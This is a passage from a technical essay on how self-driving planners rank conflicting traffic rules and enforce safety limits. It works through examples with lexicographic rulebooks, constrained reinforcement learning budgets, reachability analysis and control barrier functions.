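The collision rule eliminates pulling out immediately. The clearance rule then eliminates squeezing past, and the rule against blocking the road eliminates staying put. The robotaxi therefore waits for a gap and passes with full clearance, even though this plan breaks the line rule more than any other plan would.

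*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene, and its best path also passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. The usual method solves one optimisation problem per rule, so it slows down as rules are added. Halder's team round the violations and pack them into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits, so that an ordinary solver can minimise it. With clearance in tenths of a metre, the four plans in the table become 6013, 0504, 0010 and 0006, and the same plan wins because it has the smallest number. The actual method uses binary digits.

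The result depends on the ranking. If the line rule ranks above the rule against blocking the road, the robotaxi stays behind the van. Published planners differ on this kind of choice. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks lane lines above the minimum speed, and in one scenario the car halts behind an obstacle. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) ranks arriving above keeping the lane, so a car stuck behind a traffic jam moves into the next lane.

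### Why a weighted sum can choose differently

Many planners instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the weights are 1,000 for each metre per second of impact speed, 50 for each metre of missing clearance, 40 for a blocked road and 10 for each metre-second over the line. Staying behind the van then has the lowest total, 40, compared with 60 for passing with full clearance and 65 for squeezing past, so the robotaxi stays where it is.

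The designer can fix this by raising the weight on a blocked road to 100, which gives passing with full clearance the lowest total penalty. But if the obstruction is twice as long, the time over the line doubles. The penalty is then 120 for passing with full clearance and 100 for staying, so the robotaxi is stuck again. If the designer raises the weight to 1,000, squeezing past has the lowest penalty, at 105, and the robotaxi drives half a metre too close to the van to spend less time over a painted line. The lexicographic ranking gives the original answer in both cases. Halder and colleagues likewise object that suitable weights vary widely between scenarios.

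Strict ranking also has a weakness, because the smallest difference on the top rule outweighs everything below it. Suppose the top rule is scored by the estimated chance of hitting somebody, which is 1 in 10 million if the robotaxi stays put and 2 in 10 million if it passes. The robotaxi will never pass, however long the queue behind it. This is the "parking lot" problem again, now caused by estimates that are probably not accurate enough to tell the two risks apart.

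Esterle and colleagues relax the ranking for a similar reason. Their planner samples possible futures, and under a strict order one sampled collision could make it reject a plan that is better in every other way. They set a threshold for each rule and treat two plans as tied on that rule if both meet it. With a collision-risk threshold of one in a million, the robotaxi would pass the van. Whoever chooses that threshold decides how much collision risk to accept for the sake of lower-ranked rules.

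### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues think engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set these after public debate, and would leave the remaining choices to manufacturers. One of their experiments is a good argument for this. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. One is driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other is in the opposite lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it cannot avoid a collision. If the planner treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If the planner ranks collisions for which the car is at fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

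The second order, which Censi's team compare to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, reduces the maker's liability but results in a harder impact. A maker that chose it would therefore have a conflict of interest. But there is also a reasonable argument for it, since the people in the opposite lane did nothing to create the danger, and the German Ethics Commission held that those who create a risk must not sacrifice those who do not. The choice should therefore be made by public decision rather than by a company's software team.

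Makers have a better claim to rank the lower-priority rules than the top ones. Censi's team planned a car's path past a stationary vehicle under two rulebooks. With lane keeping ranked first, the car stayed in its lane and passed close by. With clearance ranked first, it crossed the lane boundary and left more room. The right choice may well depend on street width and local habits. A maker can study these, while a parliament cannot set the order for each street.

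The case for having a legislature make these choices is that they affect everyone on the road. In a bill on autonomous driving published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the government argued that, without harmonised international rules, the legislature had to set requirements for the vehicles and the people involved. Ranking 200 rules would go much further than that. A regulator could rank the main groups of rules and revise the order faster than a parliament could, though with a weaker public mandate.

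European rules also let a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, so a person could approve crossing the line. The operator's approval doesn't by itself make the crossing lawful. And if the operators of a large fleet approve the same manoeuvre a hundred times a day, they have adopted a general rule, even if it is unwritten.

### Is any rule still inviolable?

A rulebook gives even harm to people a score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring it by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody will at least slow down as much as possible. They don't classify any plan as infeasible, because a car with no good options still has to do something. One could object that this approach turns the strict requirement to avoid collisions into a preference.

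But no lower rule can override the one at the top. Censi's team keep human safety there, though they leave almost every other priority open to discussion. Saving time or obeying lane markings can then never justify a plan that scores worse on harm to people. The car accepts such harm only when every available plan involves some, and no duty can require the impossible. Protecting people can therefore remain a strict requirement even when the car breaks the rule about the solid line, provided that any threshold on the top rule is very low.

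*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) makes a similar separation for cars that a language model steers. It aims for actions that are provably safe and, "where possible", legal. The model ranks driving actions, and a checker translates each into temporal logic and adds the traffic rules. The checker then computes which states the car can reach without touching the predicted positions of other road users. If no state remains at some step, it rejects the action and tries the next. If every action fails, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

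The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Computing the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so Lin's team uses a somewhat larger set, and a planner must still find an actual path within it. A good ranking can also fail in use. A 2026 recall concerned software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards in construction zones.

### How well does current software follow the rules?

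Recent tests suggest that many systems have trouble obeying traffic signs even when no rules conflict. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in 5,800 simulated scenes, each built around a traffic sign. A planner succeeded if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 percent of scenes. The one that reached its destination most often, in 73.7 percent of scenes, had the lowest success rate.

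These planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores mainly show that driving well in other respects does not make a planner follow them. After training on examples of lawful driving, with the signs as an input, one planner's score rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. It disobeyed the sign in only 3.4 percent of scenes, but in another 24.7 percent it obeyed the sign and failed to reach its destination. The simulator supplied the signs directly, so the results exclude errors in reading them from camera images. The test also does not systematically combine several rules.

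Even a single rule can be hard for a vehicle to follow in rare conditions. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports tests of a driving model's compliance with the UK's Highway Code. After imitation learning, the model complied with the safe-speed rule in every clear-weather case but in only 43.6 percent of cases on icy roads. Reinforcement learning guided by the rules then raised icy-road compliance to 100 percent. The same training raised compliance with the following-distance rule by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from a starting range of 75 to 87 percent.

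*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest test to the van example, tested 14 AI models with multiple-choice questions about simulated traffic scenes. In the hardest questions, an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, and the correct answer follows priorities in Chinese traffic law. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9 percent of the single-rule questions correctly but only 44.2 percent of those with a conflict. Guessing would give 25 percent, and human drivers scored above 98 percent on a sample. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts only to 47.4 percent, so poor vision explains little of the gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Extra training on such questions brought the best of five smaller models to 60.2 percent.

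## Why is a limit on average cost not enough?

A rulebook can rank human safety above everything else, but a policy that learns by trial and error needs the same priority in its training. Most researchers provide it by limiting the average cost. They call the resulting problem a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a set-up like the one at the pedestrian crossing, and the constraint is a budget for cost. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, with a single cost, training looks for

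$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $C$ is the cost of one step and $d$ is the budget. The state-wise version has neither the sum nor the expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w\ \text{ at every step of every trip.}$$

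If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, any $w$ below 1 forbids collisions altogether.

Limits on average cost are popular partly because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so the same learning methods work for both. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint and finds that the widely used open-source libraries mostly limit total cost, either on average or for each trip, and rarely limit cost at single steps.

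### What an average lets through

If a fleet makes 20,000 trips a day and the budget is 0.001 collisions per trip, with no discounting, the fleet can have 20 collisions a day and stay within the budget.

A fleet will probably have about as many collisions as its budget allows, because training maximises reward and will use up the budget if risk saves time. Suppose the budget is one collision per thousand trips. A cautious policy never collides and earns 50 points per trip, while a hasty one earns 60 and collides on one trip in a hundred. The best mixture within the budget drives hastily on one trip in ten and earns 51 points on average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that the optimal policy may have to choose at random in this way to meet its limits exactly. The budget therefore permits some collisions in exchange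 for reward, which a strict duty to avoid them is supposed to rule out. For a fleet making 20,000 trips a day, a budget of one in a million would cut collisions to one every 50 days, but it would still permit that trade.

Two fleets can also have the same average and pose very different risks. Suppose one fleet collides on one trip in a thousand, at places scattered across the city. The other collides every time it crosses one awkward junction and nowhere else, and one trip in a thousand crosses that junction. Both fleets have 20 collisions a day and meet the budget, but a passenger in the second fleet whose route crosses the junction is certain to be in a collision.

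The average also depends on where people travel. If roadworks send one trip in a hundred through the junction, that fleet's collisions rise from 20 to 200 a day, although nobody has changed the software. An operator would notice such a junction and avoid it, but a rare combination of low sun, a wet road and a white lorry could have the same effect and would be much harder to spot.

Discounting adds another problem. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a discount of 0.99 per step for rewards, in experiments that include a driving task, and many researchers discount cost at the same rate. If the car makes ten decisions a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead is 300 steps away, and it counts for

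$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 percent of an immediate crash. With a budget of 0.001, a policy could then have a 2 percent chance of crashing 30 seconds after setting off. A policy that was certain to crash after 70 seconds would also meet the budget, because $0.99^{700}$ is about 0.0009.

This fault is the easiest to repair. Wachi and colleagues give cost its own discount factor, separate from the one for reward, and a designer could leave cost undiscounted on trips of limited length. The software then has to trace a crash back to choices it made hundreds or thousands of steps earlier, which makes learning harder.

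### Why a large crash penalty does not repair this

A designer could also drop the budget and subtract a huge penalty from the reward for every crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) examined this idea in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a year before they published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In their example of overtaking, the reward is $-r$ for a crash and otherwise between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes.

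If a crash has probability $p$ and penalty $r$, it lowers the expected reward by $pr$. When $pr$ is much smaller than 1, training may produce a policy that completes more overtakes but occasionally crashes. The penalty therefore has to be well above $1/p$. If the designer wants at most one crash in a billion manoeuvres, $r$ has to be more than a billion.

A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that the variance of the total reward $R$ satisfies

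$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2 .$$

The variance of the reward is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Crashes contribute $pr^2$ to the mean of the square, and the mean is at most $pr+(1-p)$ in absolute value. With $p=10^{-9}$ and $r=10^{9}$, the smallest $r$ that could matter, the variance is about a billion and the standard deviation about 32,000, even though the rewards of two crash-free manoeuvres never differ by more than 2. Estimating the expected reward with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 100 billion manoeuvres.

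About 999 in 1,000 training runs of a million manoeuvres would include no crash, so the penalty would have no effect on them. In a run that did include a crash, the average reward would fall by 1,000, which would obscure everything else the software could learn from that run. The usual way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, a running estimate of the normal reward. Shalev-Shwartz's team expect this to help little, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

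The lemma assumes that crashes are as rare in training as on the road. Designers can do better by simulating dangerous situations much more often than they occur and correcting the averages to account for this. But they have to know which situations to simulate, and if they guess poorly, the corrections make the averages noisy again.

The remedy in the 2016 paper is to take the strict requirement out of the learned part. A neural network learns to choose what the paper calls Desires, which are a target speed, a position across the lanes and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path). A planner that does not learn then looks for the path of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, that best fits these Desires. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle should be at about the same time. If the network chooses poorly,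 the ride may be slow or unpleasant, but the planner will still reject any path predicted to end in contact.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors tried this in a simulated double merge, where cars join from both sides and many have to cross to the other. The network was first trained to imitate human drivers, then trained against simulated cars running earlier versions of its policy. They call the result a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software, and they report no collision rates.

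A one-second path is also very short. At 16 metres per second, the speed in the example, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.7 seconds and 21 metres to stop. It could follow a path without contact for the full second and still end in an inevitable collision state. The planner therefore also needs a condition on where each path may end, such as requiring the final state to lie in a safe set.

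### A budget of zero

Much of the argument so far depends on a budget above zero. Suppose the designer sets $d=0$. Cost is never negative, so if the expected total is zero, the total must be zero on every trip, apart from events of probability zero:

$$C_t\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t}C_t\Big]=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\big(C_t=0\ \text{for all } t\big)=1 .$$

The fleet with the bad junction and the one with scattered collisions now both fail the test. Even a heavily discounted collision causes a failure, because a positive cost with a tiny positive weight still makes the total positive. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence for a damage signal that is either 0 or 1. The same approach works for a state-wise limit $w$ above zero if the designer counts only the excess, $\max(C-w,0)$, as cost.

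An average limit of zero permits the same policies as a state-wise limit, which is a strong objection to the claim that an average is not enough. Both limits also need assumptions about how other people behave, because otherwise no policy satisfies either.

The two forms differ in how well software can learn from them. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) accept that the forms are equivalent but show that this does not help in practice. They trained simulated robots with two standard methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. With a limit of 0.5 violations per run, the average fell to 0.5. With a limit of zero, robots trained with either method kept violating the constraint even after training had settled.

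### Why learning struggles at zero

PPO-Lagrangian belongs to the most common family of methods, which use a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price for cost, and it turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it adjusts the price by

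$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the policy causes more than $d$ in cost, the price goes up. If it causes less, the price comes down. With a budget of 0.001 the price can settle where the average just meets the budget.

When the budget $d$ is zero, $J_C(\pi)-d$ can never be negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. If it rises too far, for example after an unlucky batch of simulated trips, it can't come back down, and the policy may become so cautious that the car hardly moves.

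The theory of these methods also relies on some slack. It usually assumes Slater's condition, which requires a policy that stays below the budget by some margin $\varphi>0$. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses the condition to bound the correct price:

$$\lambda^{*}\ \le\ \frac{J(\pi^{*})-J(\bar\pi)}{\varphi},$$

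where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy within the budget and $\bar\pi$ is the one with slack. If the best policy earns 60 points, the slack one earns 50 and the margin is 0.001, the price is at most 10,000. As the margin shrinks, the bound grows without limit. With $d=0$ there can be no margin, because no policy has a negative cost.

Without the bound, the correct penalty for a crash is still finite. Kushwaha and colleagues show how to write a problem with finitely many states and actions as a linear program, and in a linear program with an optimal solution, some finite penalty always works. But the designer does not know it in advance, and it may be enormous. Suppose a risky overtake gains one point and leads to a crash once in a billion times. Only a penalty of at least a billion points will deter it. This is the same penalty per crash as before, so the variance returns.

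A common way to reach zero violations is to aim for a cost slightly below the budget, so that small learning errors don't push the cost over it. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) analyses this method. To tighten the limit by $\kappa$, its proof mixes the best policy with one whose cost is $\varphi$ below the budget, giving the second policy a weight of $\kappa/\varphi$. When the budget is zero, no policy can have a cost below it, so the second policy does not exist.

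*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that when software learns from data collected by another policy, no method can ensure zero violations in general without Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the safety limits with room to spare. The proof uses small problems that each have exactly one safe policy, with hidden settings determining which one it is. Real roads usually offer more than one safe way to drive, but a car designed to use every gap in traffic may come closer to this worst case.

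He et al. tried a negative cost limit. No policy can meet such a limit, so CPO does nothing except reduce cost. With a limit of −0.1 it came close to zero violations, and with −1 it reached zero, but its reward fell sharply. PPO-Lagrangian did no better than it had with a limit of zero.

They attribute much of the difficulty to the cost signal, which is zero until something goes wrong. The car approaching the pedestrian crossing has a cost of 0 at 30 metres, at 12 metres and at 8 metres, although at 8 metres it may already be too late to stop. Because the signal contains no warning, the software has to learn from violations, which a nearly safe policy almost never produces.

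He's team therefore experimented with costs that appear earlier. They first added a cost for every step that took the robot closer to the nearest hazard. CPO then quickly reached zero violations, again with poor reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept a satisfactory reward. They then searched automatically for a cost function that suited both methods, starting with 50 random ones, each a tiny neural network with 41 parameters. They trained robots with each function, kept the best tenth, altered these at random and repeated the process. Robots trained with the final cost function had no violations in any of the test environments and earned about as much reward as before. This is good evidence that an earlier signal helps, but it comes from simple robots that avoid obstacles, and having no violations in a limited number of runs does not show that the true rate is zero.

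Violations during training are a separate issue. Wachi and colleagues distinguish methods that aim for safety only after training from those that stay safe throughout. A fleet that trains in simulation can use the first kind as long as the finished policy is safe, because a simulated crash hurts nobody.

### A separate price for each state

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single multiplier, which sets the same penalty everywhere, makes a policy too cautious where there is little danger and not cautious enough where there is a lot. In the junction example, a penalty high enough to change the car's behaviour at the junction would also slow it down on every empty street.

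*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier. Because a car can be in infinitely many states, a neural network computes the multiplier from the state. The multiplier can then be high near the junction and low elsewhere. If no policy can meet the limit from a given state, every update raises that state's multiplier, so it grows without bound. At the crossing, this would happen when the car is 8 metres from a pedestrian who has just stepped out. A very high multiplier could serve as a warning that the car should never have reached that state, but it also makes training unstable.

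The 2026 paper on multiplier networks says such networks tend to oscillate during training, for several reasons. The multiplier lags behind the policy, so it is too low while the policy is becoming dangerous and too high after the policy has improved. The network also generalises, so raising the multiplier at one state also raises it at similar states that may be harmless. And once the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network can stop assigning a high multiplier there.

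The paper makes two changes. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, while the price is still catching up. It also calculates a target price for each sampled state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(\lambda(x)+\rho\,F(x),\,0\big),$$

and trains the network to match it. Here $F(x)$ is the expected discounted cost from state $x$ onwards, and $\rho$ is the strength of the squared penalty. In the older method, each update nudged the network's parameters directly, which could change the prices by the wrong amounts.

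The experiments cover eight simulated tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tests, with five training runs per method on each task. The robots range from a moving point and a simple wheeled car to a four-legged "ant", and they must reach targets, press buttons or move fast without entering forbidden areas. The new method had the best overall combination of reward and cost. Methods with an ordinary multiplier or multiplier network oscillated strongly. On the difficult button tasks, most of the other methods either broke the limits badly or became so cautious that they achieved little.

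Maps of the learned penalties look physically sensible. As a robot's speed increases, the penalty rises around an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The older multiplier network assigned a high penalty almost everywhere at high speed, so it could not separate dangerous places from safe ones.

These results don't establish that the method satisfies a strict limit. The experiments, none of which involved traffic, relaxed the limit on $F(x)$ from zero to 0.1 to avoid over-cautious policies. With a discount of 0.99, a state meets the relaxed limit even if a single violation is certain 230 steps later, since $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1. It also meets the limit with a 9 percent chance of an immediate violation and no later ones. The paper proves that the method converges to an optimal policy that meets the limits, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent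 every function exactly and that reward and cost have a convenient curved shape, which they generally don't have with neural network policies.

### Chance constraints and conditional value-at-risk

Some constraints lie between an average and a strict limit. A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a trip:

$$\Pr(\text{the car enters an unsafe state at some step})\ \le\ \delta .$$

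Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected, or average, number of unsafe steps, which is the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps. A designer can therefore enforce a chance constraint by limiting the expected number, which is easier to handle in training, but the result may be much stricter than necessary. Suppose a car that gets too close to another one usually stays too close for two seconds, or 20 steps. To keep the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.001 per trip, it can get too close on only one trip in 20,000.

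If the unsafe event is a crash that ends the trip, it can happen at most once per trip, so the expected number of crashes per trip equals the probability of a crash. A chance constraint with $\delta=0.001$ then allows the same 20 collisions a day as the average budget, and it also doesn't account for the junction.

The same limit also allows far more crashes if it applies to each step rather than each trip. A ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps, so if each step had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, about 0.6 percent of trips would end in one, or 120 a day for the same fleet.

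Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, is the average cost of the worst trips. If $Z$ is the cost of a trip and $\alpha$ is the share of trips that count as the worst, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst share begins. With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it approaches the cost of the worst trip that can happen, which is close to what a state-wise limit controls.

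CVaR is useful when some violations are worse than others. Suppose the cost of a trip is its impact speed. If, over 10,000 trips each, one fleet has ten bumps at 1 metre per second and another has a single crash at 10 metres per second, both fleets have the same average cost.

| Measure | Ten light bumps | One severe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact speed per trip (m/s) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a collision per trip | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
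| CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 trips (m/s) | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 trips (m/s) | 1 | 10 |

The two fleets have the same average cost, and a chance constraint favours the one with the severe crash. CVaR favours the fleet with the bumps only if $\alpha$ is small enough that it covers just the very worst trips. A state-wise limit of zero would exclude both fleets, while a limit of 2 metres per second would exclude only the one with the crash.

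The smaller $\alpha$ is, the fewer trips the software can learn from. If $\alpha$ is 1 in 10,000, only one trip in 10,000 contributes to the part of the average that matters. Both measures can make a budget stricter or focus it on severe harm, but if the designer pushes either towards zero risk, the problem of rare events returns.

### When an average is the right limit

A limit on the average suits costs that add up and that a good trip can offset. Kushwaha and colleagues mention total resource consumption as one example. If a fleet's electricity bill depends on its total consumption, a trip that uses less offsets one that uses more. A state-wise limit on power would only prevent the car from accelerating when it needed to.

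Preventing cars from running out of charge on the road requires a limit on the total energy used in each trip, because energy saved on other trips doesn't help a stranded car. Castellano and colleagues handle such limits by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy's choices can depend on how much has already been used. They show why this is necessary with an example in which a policy without this information has to avoid every action that uses any of the budget, even when the budget would allow several.

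An average limit also suits passenger comfort, for which a strict limit could be dangerous. Suppose passengers dislike braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. If the designer made that a state-wise limit, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would need almost 17 metres to stop, compared with just over 8 metres when braking at 6 metres per second squared. An average limit on harsh braking lets the car brake hard to avoid a child and compensate by driving smoothly the rest of the time.

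*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a cumulative limit and a state-wise limit in one training problem for robot hands. The cumulative limit covers violations that are tolerable now and then, such as excessive joint motion, and the state-wise limit covers dangerous positions of the fingers and arm. To make the state-wise limit easier to train with, the method records the highest cost so far in each run and limits its expected value. But that expected value is still an average across runs, so a hand that reaches a cost of 1 in one run out of a thousand, and otherwise has no cost, has an expected maximum of only 0.001.

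*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) switches between the two approaches. In ordinary traffic, the simulated car follows a policy that weighs reward against expected cost. When it predicts an urgent danger, a different policy takes over and restricts the car to actions in a region that it estimates to be safe. Rong and colleagues report higher success rates than existing methods. They also point out that strict limits in general have a weakness, because the software has to estimate where the safe region ends. If the estimate is too cautious, the car gives up reward unnecessarily, and if it is too generous, the car can obey the limit at every step and still crash.

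## How can a controller keep a vehicle out of states that lead to a crash?

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a wall that blocks the whole road, 20 metres ahead. Its brakes start to work 0.2 seconds after the command and then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$15\times 0.2+\frac{15^2}{2\times 6}=3+18.75=21.75\ \text{metres}.$$

The car hasn't touched anything, so it still satisfies a state-wise limit that forbids only contact. But even if it brakes immediately, it will hit the wall at about 4.6 metres per second. A limit that prevents this crash has to apply earlier, while the car can still stop.

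### Inevitable collision states and safe sets

The car is already in an inevitable collision state, from which every possible path ends in a crash. Fraichard and Asama introduced the idea in *Inevitable collision states* and apply it to both fixed and moving obstacles. At 14 metres per second, the car in the example would need 19.1 metres to stop, which would leave it just short of the wall, while at 30 metres per second it would need 81 metres. LaValle likewise explains in a textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, that at low speeds the states that lead to a crash are hardly more than the obstacle itself, but the region grows dramatically as the speed rises.

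Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* that a controller must check both where an action leads next and whether it will force the car into an unsafe state later. Checking every sequence of actions takes far too long. A car that chooses among four actions every 0.2 seconds has about $10^{15}$ possible sequences over five seconds, before counting what other vehicles might do.

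A safe set makes this search unnecessary. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the vehicle inside it despite any disturbance within stated limits. If the vehicle starts in the set and the controller always chooses such an action, the controller only needs to check one step at a time.

The states from which the car can stop before the wall form a safe set. The Vienna Convention's duty to be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction describes much the same set. The states more than 10 metres from the wall don't form a safe set, because a car 11 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second can't avoid leaving the set.

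Standing still is also a safe set with respect to the wall, but a controller that kept to it would never drive anywhere, so the aim is to find a large safe set. In moving traffic, even a stationary car, like the one at the red light, may not be safe. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that a robot can't in general ensure its safety forever.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest set of safe states by calculating backwards from the crash. It treats driving as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another driver (*DualGuard MPPI*, 2025).

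The calculation starts with a function $l(x)$, the distance from state $x$ to the nearest collision, which is zero or negative if the car is already in one. Over a whole trip, the smallest value of $l$ records the closest approach. The controller chooses its actions to make that value as large as possible, and the calculation assumes that the disturbance makes it as small as possible. The result is the value $V(x)$, the closest approach in the worst case. In discrete time steps it satisfies

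$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the control, $d$ is the disturbance and $f$ gives the next state. A computer starts with $V=l$ on a grid of states and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

The states where $V\le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) defines as the states from which the disturbance can force a collision whatever the controller does. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that everything outside the tube is the largest safe set.

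In the wall example, if we ignore the 0.2-second delay, $V$ is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 20 metres, $V$ is $20-18.75=1.25$ metres, so the car is safe. But if the road may be damp enough to reduce braking to 5 metres per second squared, the worst-case $V$ is $20-22.5=-2.5$ metres, so the same state lies in the tube.

A safety filter can then let the learned policy drive while $V$ is positive and switch to the best evasive control when $V$ reaches zero. *ConDR* (2026) uses this rule. A practical filter should switch slightly earlier, because once $V$ is negative it may be too late to avoid a crash.

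The method is limited by the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With 100 values for each quantity, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points. A car that can also steer needs at least five quantities (two for position, plus heading, speed and steering angle), which makes $10^{10}$ points, and a second such car raises the number to $10^{20}$. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five quantities.

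Neural networks can approximate $V$ in larger problems, but an approximation may class a dangerous state as safe. *ConDR* aims for networks that err on the side of caution. In simulated flight and pursuit problems, its filters had the lowest collision rates of the methods compared, but they prevented all collisions in only some tests.

*DualShield* (2026) tested reachability in simulated traffic with adversarial drivers. A planner that only penalised getting close to other vehicles collided in 10 percent of runs. With DualGuard MPPI, which adds reachability, the vehicle had no collisions, but it hesitated, took longer and drove more jerkily. The DualShield method also had no collisions and completed every run. It needed more computing time than the other methods, mainly because it queried the value function so often.

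### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) describes a safe set with a formula, so the car needs no grid. For the wall, again without reaction time, one can use

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ is the speed and $a$ is the strongest braking, 6 metres per second squared. This is the same function as $V$. The car can stop in time as long as $h$ is not negative.

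The filter limits how fast the margin $h$ may fall. A simple condition is that the rate of change of $h$ must be at least $-h$ per second, which lets $h$ shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. After $t$ seconds, $h$ is still at least $e^{-t}$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. Control theorists call this property forward invariance.

If the car brakes at $b$, the distance shrinks at rate $v$, but the braking distance shrinks too, at rate $vb/a$. The condition becomes

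$$-v+\frac{vb}{a}\ \ge\ -h\qquad\text{or}\qquad b\ \ge\ a\left(1-\frac{h}{v}\right).$$

With the wall 30 metres ahead, $h=30-18.75=11.25$ metres, and the car must brake at at least $6\times(1-11.25/15)=1.5$ metres per second squared. The table gives the minimum braking at other distances for the same speed.

| Distance to the wall (m) | $h$ (m) | Least braking at 15 m/s (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.25 | none; the car may even accelerate by up to 2.5 |
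| 33.75 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 11.25 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 18.75 | 0 | 6 |

The required braking never exceeds 6 while $h$ is zero or more, so the car can always comply.

At 30 metres, if the policy proposes holding its speed, the filter changes this to braking at 1.5, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 3 unchanged. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) apply this smallest-change rule to steering and speed together to keep cars within the edges of the road. Up to 40 times a second, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. They found the filter reliable in simulations of roads with complicated edges.

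### Why the barrier has to include braking

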